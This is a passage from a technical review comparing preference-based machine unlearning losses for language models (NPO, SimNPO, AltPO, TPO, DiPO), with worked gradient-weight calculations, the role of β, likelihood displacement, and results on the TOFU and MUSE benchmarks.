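Without the reference model, the weight depends on how probable the answer is, not on how far its probability has fallen. With β = 2.5, the weight is 0.99 for a memorised answer with probability p = 0.99, 0.44 at p = 0.6 and 0.04 at p = 0.2. The first update therefore gives little weight to an answer the model never knew.

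SimNPO divides β by the answer's length, which is why its values of β look so much larger than NPO's. For a 25-token answer, the brake responds to each nat about as strongly with a β of 2.5 in SimNPO as with a β of 0.1 in NPO.

The formula also shows that SimNPO still starts out much like gradient ascent. On TOFU, where p is about 0.99 for the original answers, nearly all the weights start close to 1, so the initial updates differ from NPO's mainly in being divided by length. Fan and colleagues tested this division separately by letting β go to 0, which removes the brake and leaves gradient ascent with each example divided by its length. With a retain loss added to both, this reached a much better forget quality than ordinary gradient ascent. Much of SimNPO's advantage may therefore come from the length normalisation.

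A rough calculation in their appendix supports this. It treats the log-probability per token as a linear function of the parameters and leaves out the reference model. The number of steps NPO needs to halve the probability per token is then inversely proportional to the answer's length, so the model forgets longer answers first. SimNPO needs the same number of steps at every length.

Across the settings that Fan and colleagues tried on the 5% task, using no target margin (γ = 0) consistently gave the best balance between forgetting and utility, and larger margins reduced utility.

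### Tests on artificial sequences, TOFU and MUSE

Fan and colleagues trained a small four-layer language model on Markov chains so that they could control length and memorisation exactly. These are random sequences in which each symbol, here one of ten, depends only on the one before. The sequences to retain moved mostly among symbols 1 to 3. One kind of sequence to forget moved mostly among 4 to 6, and the other mostly among 7 to 9.

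In one version, the first kind of forget sequence had 20 symbols and the second only 5. When the short sequences were forgotten as thoroughly as in the retrained model, NPO had damaged the model's predictions on the retain sequences more than SimNPO had. In another version, all sequences had 20 symbols, but the model had never seen the second kind before unlearning. For the same damage to the retain sequences, NPO forgot the two kinds less evenly than SimNPO did. Both results agree with the theory, but each run had only 50 updates, and the "weakly memorised" sequences were again ones the model had never seen.

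On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B, the gains are smaller than they look.

| Task | Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of retain-set answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| | SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| | SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

On the 5% task, the two forget qualities correspond to largest gaps of about 0.07 and 0.05, a difference of roughly four questions out of 200. On the 10% task, the gaps are about 0.08 and 0.07. The difference in what the models retained on the 10% task is more convincing. Both methods still did damage that is only partly reflected in the utility score. With SimNPO on the 5% task, the average probability of retain-set answers fell from 0.99 to 0.56, but utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.58 because some scores on real authors and world facts went up.

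SimNPO's answers were cleaner in the examples that Fan and colleagues print. When asked about the professions of Hina Ameen's parents, the NPO and SimNPO models both gave the made-up answer of research scientist and counsellor, and the NPO model then added "Unterscheidung between different types of professionals can be challenging". But when asked about another writer's style, both models repeated the word "running".

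MUSE is a benchmark for making models forget running text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It measures how much of the text a model can reproduce word for word and how well the model answers questions about the forget set and the retain set.

| Text | Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
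| | NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| | SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| | NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| | SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| | Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

SimNPO keeps twice as much knowledge of the retain set as NPO on the books, but only two points more on the news articles. Neither method comes close to the retrained model. On the news articles, both remove almost all word-for-word recall, some of which the retrained model keeps, but they leave too much of the knowledge. On the books, both remove far more than retraining would. On MUSE's privacy score, where 0 is ideal, SimNPO scored 73 and NPO 109 for the news articles, so an outsider could still tell that either model had undergone unlearning.

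In a test on hazardous biology knowledge, SimNPO and NPO made the model forget equally well. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 0.59 to 0.48 with SimNPO and to 0.44 with NPO. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO still works by moving the model away from the original, so it always reduces utility somewhat.

### Why NPO's score differs between papers

Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO on the 5% task, while Mekala and colleagues report 0.24 for the same method, model and task. The difference amounts to about eight questions out of 200, which is smaller than the scores suggest but larger than SimNPO's lead over NPO.

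On this task, Fan and colleagues trained NPO for up to 20 passes through the forget set and kept the best model. Mekala and colleagues trained for 10 passes and always used the last checkpoint. They also chose their settings by a score that combined forgetting with utility, and their NPO model kept a utility of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for Fan and colleagues' model. The higher forget quality that Fan and colleagues reported therefore came with a greater loss of utility and a more favourable choice of checkpoint.

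On the 10% task the order is reversed. Mekala and colleagues report 0.68 for NPO, while Fan and colleagues report 0.29. Both trained for 10 passes this time, but differences in tuning may explain the gap. Fan and colleagues used one learning rate and retain-loss weights between 0.5 and 1.5, while Mekala and colleagues tried three learning rates and weights of 1, 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues had found that NPO's forget quality on this task improved as the retain-loss weight rose to 2.

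Some of SimNPO's published lead over NPO, and so some of the case against the reference model, probably comes from a weakly tuned NPO baseline. With the settings of Mekala and colleagues, NPO did better on the 10% task than SimNPO did in its own paper, with a forget quality of 0.68 against 0.45 and a utility of 0.64 against 0.62. That NPO model was hardly a success, though, because it wrote a great deal of nonsense about the forgotten writers. The comparison by Dorna and colleagues is better evidence for SimNPO because they didn't invent either method. They found SimNPO well ahead of NPO once they counted privacy.

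### Leaving the reference out of forgetting pairs

*CiPO* uses the SimPO loss for its pairs of false and original reasoning. It argues that the loss's per-token average suits long chains of thought, and that the update should not be anchored to a reference model, which "may still encode the forgotten association".

The offset analysis supports this only in part. The reference model does contain the fact, but it doesn't pull the current model back towards it, because it has no effect on the direction of a pair's gradient. It can do harm by reducing the weight while the original answer is still far ahead. In the worked example, if both answers have 12 tokens and β is 2.5, SimPO's weight at −15 and −35 is 1.97 before the division by length, compared with 0.24 for AltPO.

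CiPO also draws new rejected answers in every round, and a reference model could help with these, because it makes training push harder against answers that have become more probable since unlearning began. Suppose the model has switched to a rewording of the fact, whose log-probability has risen from −30 to −10, while that of the false answer has risen from −45 to −35. The margin is 10 − 20 = −10, so at β = 0.1 the weight would be 1.46, higher than at the start of training. *CiPO* doesn't report results for the DPO loss on the same pairs, so we can't tell from its results whether leaving out the reference model helped.

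A reference-free loss also has a different stopping point, which may not suit forgetting. SimPO keeps training at close to full strength until the false answer overtakes the original. With γ = 1 and β = 2.5, the false answer has to lead by 0.4 nats per token before the weight falls to 1. A 12-token false answer would then be about 120 times as probable as the original. Nothing in a retrained model's training would make it favour one invented answer so strongly.

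Leaving out the reference model also removes the anchor to the original model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO, which has no reference model, leaves a model freer to drift or collapse and can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, and credit a small learning rate, training data from many domains and the general robustness of language models. A forget set about twenty writers covers few domains, so preventing drift depends more on the retain loss. *CiPO* reports unstable control of the KL divergence when preference training began without a warm-up, even though the loss already included next-token training on the false answers.

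Still, a method can keep a model from drifting quickly from its starting point without using a reference model. Fan and colleagues measured this drift on TOFU. SimNPO, which has no reference model, drifted at about the same logarithmic rate as NPO, and much more slowly than gradient ascent.

### Storing or updating the reference

Reference-free losses also save memory and time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, doing without a second copy of a 70-billion-parameter model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes. Meng and colleagues found that, with an 8-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors, SimPO took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory per processor than a standard DPO program. They note that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if the program ran the reference model separately, though few programs do.

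AltPO's version of the 10% task has 400 original answers and 2,000 perturbed ones, so the program can compute all 2,400 reference log-probabilities once and store them in about 10 kilobytes. Saving memory is therefore a poor reason to drop the reference model from AltPO, but a better one to drop it from CiPO, where the reference model would have to process new rejected answers in each round.

Another option is to keep the reference model but update it. Chen and colleagues recommend iterative versions of DPO, some of which replace the reference with the current model from time to time. In the worked example, an update at −15 and −35 would reduce the offset from 40 to 20 and bring the weight back from 0.24 to 1. Training would then return to full strength on a pair whose original answer is still more likely than the perturbed one.

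But each update to the reference model also restores the full weight of pairs that have already moved far enough. If the program replaced the reference model after every step, every margin would stay at 0 and every weight at 1. The loss would then be the difference between the two log-probabilities. Mekala and colleagues tested that version of AltPO and got sensible answers to only about half of the forget questions.

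## What happens when the two answers share most of their words?

The reference model affects only how much each pair counts in training. The direction of the update depends on the two answers, and a perturbed answer is often the original sentence with a few words replaced. The table splits up the original answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents and the first of the five perturbed versions that Mekala and colleagues print.

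| Part | Original answer | Perturbed answer | The two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are | (same) | cancel exactly |
| Description | distinguished | unique | reinforce each other |
| Link | with her father working as a | (same) | partly cancel |
| Father's job | civil engineer | florist | mostly reinforce each other |
| Link | and her mother being | (same) | partly cancel |
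| Mother's job | unemployed | a renowned chef | mostly reinforce each other |

Sixteen of the original's twenty words also appear in the perturbed answer, in the same order.

### Word by word through the pair

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too. AltPO subtracts the original answer's sum from the perturbed answer's. In the opening, the model predicts the same six words from the same preceding text in both answers, so their terms cancel and the pair neither strengthens nor weakens these words. *TAB-PO* (2026), which studies DPO on structured records, points out that if the model is unsure of a shared word, DPO gives it no direct signal to restore that word.

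At the seventh word, the model chooses between "distinguished" and "unique" in the same context. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability p raises its raw score by 1 − p and lowers each other token's score in proportion to its own probability. Subtracting the two gradients cancels the proportional parts and leaves a push of +1 on "unique" and −1 on "distinguished". If "distinguished" has a probability of 0.99, gradient ascent and NPO start with a push of 0.01 against it, a hundred times weaker.

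Training can widen the margin by replacing "distinguished" with "unique", although the model was never meant to forget that word. Suppose training cuts the probability of "distinguished" from 0.99 to 0.01 and raises that of "unique" from 0.001 to 0.9. This adds 11.4 nats to the margin. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight then falls from 1 to 0.48, even if the model still knows both parents' jobs.

The contexts differ after the seventh word, so the gradients for shared words cancel only to the extent that the model processes the two contexts similarly. Where the answers name the father's job, the gradient from the original answer is weak at first because the model gives "civil" a probability of almost 1. Most of the initial push against "civil" comes from the perturbed answer, which raises the probability of "florist" and so lowers that of whatever the model would otherwise have written there.

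Using several perturbed answers helps spread the changes across the answer. Of the five for this question, two start to differ from the original at the seventh word, two at the second and one at the first.

A refusal such as "I don't know" differs from the original answer at the first word and shares almost none of its wording, so little cancels. IdkPO therefore lowers the probability of the whole original sentence, including phrases like "with her father working as a" that the model needs for describing other writers. This may partly explain why IdkPO damaged the model's text more than AltPO did.

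### When both answers become less probable

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Write g₊ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g₋ for that of the rejected answer's. A small gradient step of size η on one pair, with gradient weight w, changes the two log-probabilities by about

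preferred: η × w × (g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋),

rejected: η × w × (g₊·g₋ − g₋·g₋),

where the dot stands for the inner product. The preferred answer falls if the overlap g₊·g₋ is larger than g₊·g₊, and the rejected answer then falls even further.

Shared words tend to increase the overlap between the two answers' gradients. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ in a single token. If that token comes last, DPO behaves as intended. If it comes in the middle, one training step will probably lower the probability of both answers, because the same words then follow in almost the same context and their gradients are highly correlated. AltPO's pairs usually have changes in the middle.

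In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues had also blamed similar wording, which they measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other). Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long answers or many examples. They used DPO to train models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

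| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The last row is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. The model calculates each word's raw score as the inner product of its internal state and that word's vector. Training moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out, and moving the state along what remains can raise the score of "Yes".

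For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES. It adds up the model's internal states over the words of each answer, giving H₊ for the preferred answer and H₋ for the rejected one:

CHES = H₊·H₋ − H₊·H₊.

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for displacement, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences, the order of the scores exactly matched the order of the falls, and pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more probable. Edit distance didn't identify the harmful pairs, but chat datasets probably contain few near-copies, so this result doesn't show that pairs like AltPO's are harmless.

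Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written themselves. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B.

### What carries over to forgetting

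None of these experiments made a model forget anything, and the pairs used for forgetting start out differently. The perturbed answer's probability can fall only if g₋ is longer than g₊. At the start, g₋ is small because the model has memorised the original answer, and g₊ is large because the perturbed answer contains unfamiliar words. The perturbed answer's probability should therefore rise at first. The risk of a fall grows once the original answer has become improbable and g₋ has grown, but by then the gradient weight has shrunk. This argument considers one pair and plain gradient steps, so other pairs or the AdamW optimiser could change the outcome.

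In forgetting, it also matters less whether the perturbed answer itself becomes more probable. Another invented job for Hsiao's father would do just as well as florist, whereas a rewording of the true answer would mean that forgetting had failed. Mekala and colleagues had the AltPO model choose its most probable token at every step, and its output gave Hsiao's parents as an actor and a military officer. Neither job appears in the five perturbed answers they print. In this example, at least, probability seems to have moved to a harmless answer outside the training pairs.

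*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives direct evidence of displacement in forgetting, describing a "squeezing effect" under losses that have no preferred answer. Under gradient ascent, likely answers gain probability at first but later collapse as well. Under NPO, probable paraphrases of the original answer keep their gains, and the model's replies stay closer in meaning to the original than a retrained model's do.

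*ReLearn* (2025) describes the same process for single tokens as a "probability seesaw". Reducing the probability of the most likely token initially raises that of the second most likely, which may be just as sensitive. Further training spreads the probability over random tokens. If no other token was likely to begin with, the probability moves to random tokens straight away.

A pair might do better because of how training changes the raw scores. When NPO lowers one token's score, it raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability, which favours the next most likely token. With a pair, these increases cancel at the first changed word, because training towards the new answer lowers the same scores by the same amount. No experiment has tested whether AltPO therefore leaves fewer paraphrases behind.

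### Supporting the preferred answer

One remedy for displacement is to add ordinary next-token training on the preferred answer:

L = −log σ(β × margin) − λ × log P(preferred answer),

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. It supports every word of the preferred answer, including the shared ones that cancel in the DPO loss. In the experiment on unsafe requests, it prevented the fall in refusals. The closest test on forgetting is in *CiPO*, where results got worse without next-token training on the false answers, whether in the warm-up or in the later rounds. A drawback for forgetting is that the gradient weight doesn't apply to the extra term, so the model goes on learning the false answer after the pair has otherwise stopped mattering.

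Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly well, but refusals fell when they kept more. A developer can't discard 95% of a forget set, since that would leave 20 of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% task. But the developer could generate many perturbed answers to each question and keep those with the lowest scores. Nobody appears to have tried this for forgetting.

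*GAW-PO* (2026) keeps all the pairs and instead adjusts the penalty on each rejected token according to how much the token's gradient overlaps with the gradients of preferred answers, both in its own pair and across the dataset. This method also comes from ordinary preference training.

### Training on the words that carry the fact

If most of an answer is harmless, the forgetting loss could ignore the harmless words. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) divides each original answer into unwanted words and general words. In "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", ChatGPT marks only the place as unwanted. An alternative uses DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts hidden words. A word counts as general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly from the rest of the sentence.

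Their loss, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), is

L = −(2/β) × log σ(β × d) − log P(general words),

where d is the average amount by which the unwanted words' raw scores have fallen below those of the reference model. There is no perturbed answer. TPO uses raw scores because a word's probability can also fall when other words' scores rise, which would disturb the rest of the distribution. At a memorised word, it gives the same kind of strong downward push as a pair does, divided by the number of unwanted tokens. There is a loophole, however. Lowering all the raw scores by the same amount would reduce the loss without changing any probability.

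The experiments on TOFU's 5% task show why the loss has two parts. NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74% and the model became worse at predicting the general words, so leaving those words out of the loss is evidently not enough to protect them. Adding next-token training on the general words slowed the decline, and replacing NPO with the raw-score loss preserved most of the utility at a similar forget quality.

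On Llama-2-7B, TPO's forget quality exceeded 0.9 on all three TOFU tasks. The model kept more than 85% of its utility on the 1% and 5% tasks and 70% on the 10% task. These results come from the pass with the highest forget quality.

Asking ChatGPT to mark the words means sending it the private data. *Direct Token Optimization* (Lee, Liu and Xiong, 2025) avoids this by using the model itself to choose them. It replaces one token at a time in the earlier part of an answer with a meaningless symbol and measures how much less probable the last quarter becomes. The 20% of tokens with the largest effect become targets. Training alternates between gradient ascent on the targets and a KL penalty that keeps predictions for the other tokens close to the original model's. The method does not use a preference loss and needs no retain set or second answer.

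The method cannot target tokens in the last quarter of an answer. In Hsiao's answer, that part is "and her mother being unemployed", so it would miss her mother's employment status. For another writer, the method picked his name and the word "celebrated", while ChatGPT picked his genre.

On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, direct token optimisation reached a forget quality of 0.77, while utility fell from 0.63 to 0.60. On the 5% task, it barely passed, with a forget quality of 0.09, and utility fell to 0.44. When asked for two books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model changed "Promise by the Seine" to "Promise by the Sea", which Lee and colleagues present as successful forgetting. On the Harry Potter text in MUSE, word-for-word recall fell only from 99.7 to 88.4. It fell to 19.3 without the KL penalty, so the penalty had preserved recall of the text as well as protecting the other tokens.

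### Altering the distribution instead of the sentence

Qin and colleagues do without a second sentence in another way. Their distribution preference optimisation (DiPO) creates a preferred and a rejected probability distribution for the next token at every position in the original answer. It takes the model's raw scores z and copies the highest ones, for example the top 5%, into a vector m that is zero elsewhere. Then

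preferred distribution = softmax(z − α × m),

rejected distribution = softmax(z + α × m),

where softmax converts raw scores into probabilities and α sets the size of the change. The loss is −log σ(β × margin), as in DPO, but with a different margin:

margin = [KL(rejected, current) − KL(preferred, current)] − [KL(rejected, reference) − KL(preferred, reference)],

summed over all positions. If the two constructed distributions stay fixed, this simplifies to

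margin = sum over positions and tokens of (preferred probability − rejected probability) × the token's log-ratio.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that only three words could follow "working as a". Their raw scores in m are 10 for "civil", 6 for "florist" and 5 for "dentist".

| Word | Current probability | Preferred | Rejected | Push on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| civil | 0.976 | 0.821 | 0.997 | −0.18 |
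| florist | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.002 | +0.11 |
| dentist | 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.001 | +0.07 |

Training on an AltPO pair makes one word more likely and another less likely at the point where the two answers first differ. DiPO spreads the increase over several alternatives, and it avoids the problem of similar words in slightly different contexts because both of its distributions share the same context. "Civil" is still the most likely word in the preferred distribution, but training can push its probability lower because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

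However, DiPO does not distinguish words that carry facts from those that don't, so it also suppresses the most probable word in "The parents of". Qin and colleagues argue that suppressing a few likely tokens does little harm, and they counteract it by applying the same loss to the retain set with the two distributions swapped. This retain loss is essential. When an ordinary one replaced it, forget quality on the 10% task fell from 0.84 to 3 × 10⁻⁵, while utility rose from 0.56 to 0.65.

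With the swapped version, forget quality over five seeds, each taken at its best pass, averaged 0.99 on the 1% task, 0.95 on the 5% task and 0.86 on the 10% task. Utility was between 0.56 and 0.59. On the 10% task, DiPO's largest gap from the retrained model was about 0.05, compared with 0.06 for AltPO's best run and 0.07 for NPO with a retain loss. DiPO's lead over AltPO is therefore about three questions out of 300.

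One of the examples printed as a success is also doubtful. Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English. The DiPO model replied that her newest works are in Chinese, but still mentioned "her earlier works written in English".

Both TPO and DiPO can be applied to running text without writing false versions of it. The next table compares their results from two separate experiments on MUSE's news articles. All the unlearning methods include a retain loss, and the ideal privacy score is 0.

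| Experiment | Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 54.6 | −99.8 |
| | NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 109.6 |
| | TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | 43.7 | −6.1 |
| | Retrained | 19.8 | 31.7 | 55.3 | 0 |
| DiPO | Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | −99.8 |
| | NPO | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
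| | DiPO | 31.7 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 98.1 |
| | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 0 |

DiPO preserves almost all knowledge of the retain set, and TPO comes much closer to the ideal privacy score. But both remove at most about a third of the forget-set knowledge that retraining would remove.

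## How does the temperature change forgetting and utility?

Most of the worked examples so far use a β of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used the same value for all their DPO runs on TOFU because people commonly consider it the best choice. That view comes from training chatbots, though, and forgetting may need a different value.

Zhang and colleagues call β the inverse temperature, and others call it the temperature. Both names make sense. In the derivation of DPO, the best model is proportional to exp(reward ÷ β), so β divides the reward, as a temperature would. In the loss, σ(β × margin), β multiplies the margin, as an inverse temperature would. The loss is what matters for forgetting, so a high temperature here means a small β. Neither name refers to the sampling temperature used to generate perturbed answers.

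### How soon the updates weaken

The gradient weight, w = 2σ(−β × margin), falls to one half when β × margin reaches ln 3, so

margin at half weight = ln 3 ÷ β.

By then, the perturbed answer's probability relative to the original's has grown by a factor of 3^(1/β). That factor is 9 at β = 0.5, about 59,000 at β = 0.1 and 3.5 billion at β = 0.05.

A simple model of training shows how much this slows forgetting. Suppose that a step with weight 1 widens the margin by one nat. A step with weight w then widens it by w nats, and adding up the steps gives

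steps needed = ½ × [margin + (e^(β × margin) − 1) ÷ β].

The table applies this to the earlier worked example. The original answer's log-probability starts 40 nats above the perturbed answer's, so the two answers become equally probable at a margin of 40.

| β | Margin at half weight | Weight at margin 20 | Weight at margin 40 | Steps to margin 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.0001 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 485 million |
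| 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 288 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 84 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 45 |
| Close to 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 40 |

At 32 questions per update, ten passes over TOFU's 10% task make about 125 updates. If each full-strength update moved the margin by one nat, the two answers would become equally probable within that time at a β of 0.05, but not at 0.1. The one-nat step is an assumption, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. With a large β, training can end while the model still strongly favours the original answer, whereas a small β keeps the updates strong for much longer, which gives them more time to damage other knowledge.

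### The two extremes

As β approaches 0, the brake disappears. For small x, log(1 + e^(−x)) is approximately ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8. Substituting β × margin for x in the AltPO loss, and minus β × log-ratio in the NPO loss, gives

AltPO loss ≈ (2 ln 2)/β − margin + β × margin²/4,

NPO loss ≈ (2 ln 2)/β + log-ratio + β × log-ratio²/4.

As β shrinks, the first term becomes infinite, but it doesn't affect training because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The last term vanishes. NPO's loss reduces to the log-ratio of the original answer, which is the gradient ascent loss plus a constant, as Zhang and colleagues proved. AltPO's loss reduces to log P(original) − log P(perturbed), again plus a constant. When β is small but not zero, the squared term begins to act as a brake by penalising large margins in proportion to β.

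At the other extreme, as β grows without limit, the AltPO loss approaches 2 × max(0, −margin). The loss is then zero as soon as the perturbed answer has gained at all on the original, and the pair affects training again only if other updates push its margin below zero.

### AltPO without its brake

Mekala and colleagues tested the lower extreme with AltNLL, a version of AltPO that uses the plain difference between the two log-probabilities. This is AltPO with β at zero, so their test is the most direct evidence on the effect of β for perturbed-answer pairs.

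Their results include two similar comparisons, one for AltPO with a single perturbed answer per question and one for NPO, whose version without a brake is gradient ascent with a retain loss. All results in the table are for Llama-2-7B on the 10% task. "Gap" is the largest difference from the retrained model, inferred from the forget quality, and "clean text" is the average probability that an answer isn't gibberish.

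| Method | Brake | Forget quality | Gap | Model utility | Sensible answers | Clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO, five perturbed answers | Yes | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | No | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| AltPO, one perturbed answer | Yes | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | No | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
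| | No | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Removing the brake moved the model further from the retrained one in all three comparisons. With five perturbed answers, the model kept its utility but wrote nonsense about the forgotten writers, while with one, its answers stayed sensible but its utility fell. A developer who chose β by model utility alone would have missed the damage in two of the three cases.

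Training towards perturbed answers also seems to limit the harm when nothing slows the forgetting. With five perturbed answers, about half of the model's answers still made sense, compared with 1% under gradient ascent with a retain loss.

With one perturbed answer, forget quality may have fallen because training made false answers too probable, not because the model remembered more.

These comparisons show that some brake is better than none, but not which β is best. Mekala and colleagues also tuned their methods separately, so the learning rate and retain-loss weight may differ between the versions with and without a brake.

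### AltPO's search over β

For AltPO, Mekala and colleagues tried β at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, but they don't report which value worked best or how each one scored. Their paper therefore doesn't contain a usable β sweep for perturbed answers. All four values also reduce the weight fairly weakly, leaving it at 0.24 or more at a margin of 20.

Their rule for choosing a winner matters too. It gives each combination of settings the score

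1 ÷ [(U + 0.1) × (F + 0.1)],

where U is the fraction of model utility lost and F is log(forget quality) divided by its value before unlearning. On the 10% task, a model with a forget quality of 0.74 and no loss of utility scores about 94. If its forget quality were 0.14, it would score 70. If it instead kept the forget quality of 0.74 but lost 5% of its utility, it would score 63. The rule therefore favours settings that preserve utility. It ignores what the model writes about the forgotten people, so it could select a β that produces nonsense there.

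### Sweeps with NPO

More detailed results on β come from NPO, which slows training in the same way but has no perturbed answer. Zhang and colleagues ran a small simulation with two possible labels and plotted the model's distance from the retrained one on the forget and retain examples during training. As they reduced β, NPO's path approached that of gradient ascent, as the mathematics predicts.

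They also searched for the best β in two versions of the simulation. When the forget and retain examples came from different distributions, they chose a β of 1 for NPO and 0.1 for DPO with a retain loss. When the inputs came from the same distribution, they chose 10 for NPO and 5 for DPO. The best β changed by a factor of 10 for NPO and 50 for DPO between two nearly identical tasks.

Wang and colleagues studied β on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, using the gradient measure described earlier, which estimates how the next training step will affect performance on a given dataset. With a larger β, NPO's effects were smaller and settled sooner. At β = 1 or 2, NPO harmed performance on other data clearly less than it affected the forget set. As β fell, both effects grew and the difference between them shrank, so NPO behaved more like gradient ascent.

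They found that the gradient weight, besides stopping training early, tends to be larger for examples that can be forgotten with little harm to other knowledge, although those examples also contribute less to forgetting. A larger β separated these examples from the more harmful ones more clearly, but still imperfectly. At β = 2, some of the most harmful examples still had weights between 0.6 and 0.8.

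In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested ten values of β, from 0.05 to 10. One value of β might cause more forgetting while another preserves more performance on other data, so they first brought the models to a similar level of performance. They did this by mixing each unlearned model's weights with those of the original model until its performance on other data was within 5% of the original's for Llama-2-7B, or 10% for Phi-1.5, a smaller model. Then they compared how much of the forget set each model retained.

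The table shows part of the sweep for Llama-2-7B. The numbers are extraction strengths (how much of an answer the model can complete), so lower numbers mean more forgetting. The last two columns are for a variant of NPO that calculates a separate weight for each token.

| β | NPO, 1% | NPO, 5% | NPO, 10% | Per-token, 5% | Per-token, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
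| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

On the 1% task, a smaller β clearly made NPO forget more, but part of this advantage is limited to the original wording. When the test used rephrased answers, extraction strength was 0.25 at β = 0.05 and reached its lowest value, 0.19, at β = 0.7 and 1.

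On the 5% and 10% tasks, NPO shows no clear trend, possibly because much of its forgetting there was general damage that disappears when the model recovers its other knowledge. With β at 0.5 on the 5% task, before mixing, extraction strength fell from 0.77 to 0.08 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.17 on the retain set. Mixing then raised it to 0.78 on the retain set and 0.50 on the forget set. Changing β alters how far the model moves, but this experiment gives little sign that it helps NPO separate the knowledge it should remove from the knowledge it should keep.

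Unlike ordinary NPO, its per-token variant forgot much more at large values of β, with other knowledge restored. NPO pushes less on every token once the whole answer has become improbable, whereas the variant stops pushing on each token as that token becomes improbable. The same β can therefore be too large for one loss and too small for another. AltPO is like ordinary NPO here because it uses one weight for each pair.

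The Phi-1.5 results give some support to the idea that a large β makes the model forget too little. On the 10% task, extraction strength started at 0.48 and ended at 0.44 with β = 0.05 and at 0.55 with β = 10. The differences are small, and the sweep has only one value per setting, with no error range. Wang and colleagues chose β = 0.5 for NPO on every task and both models.

### A sweep on news articles

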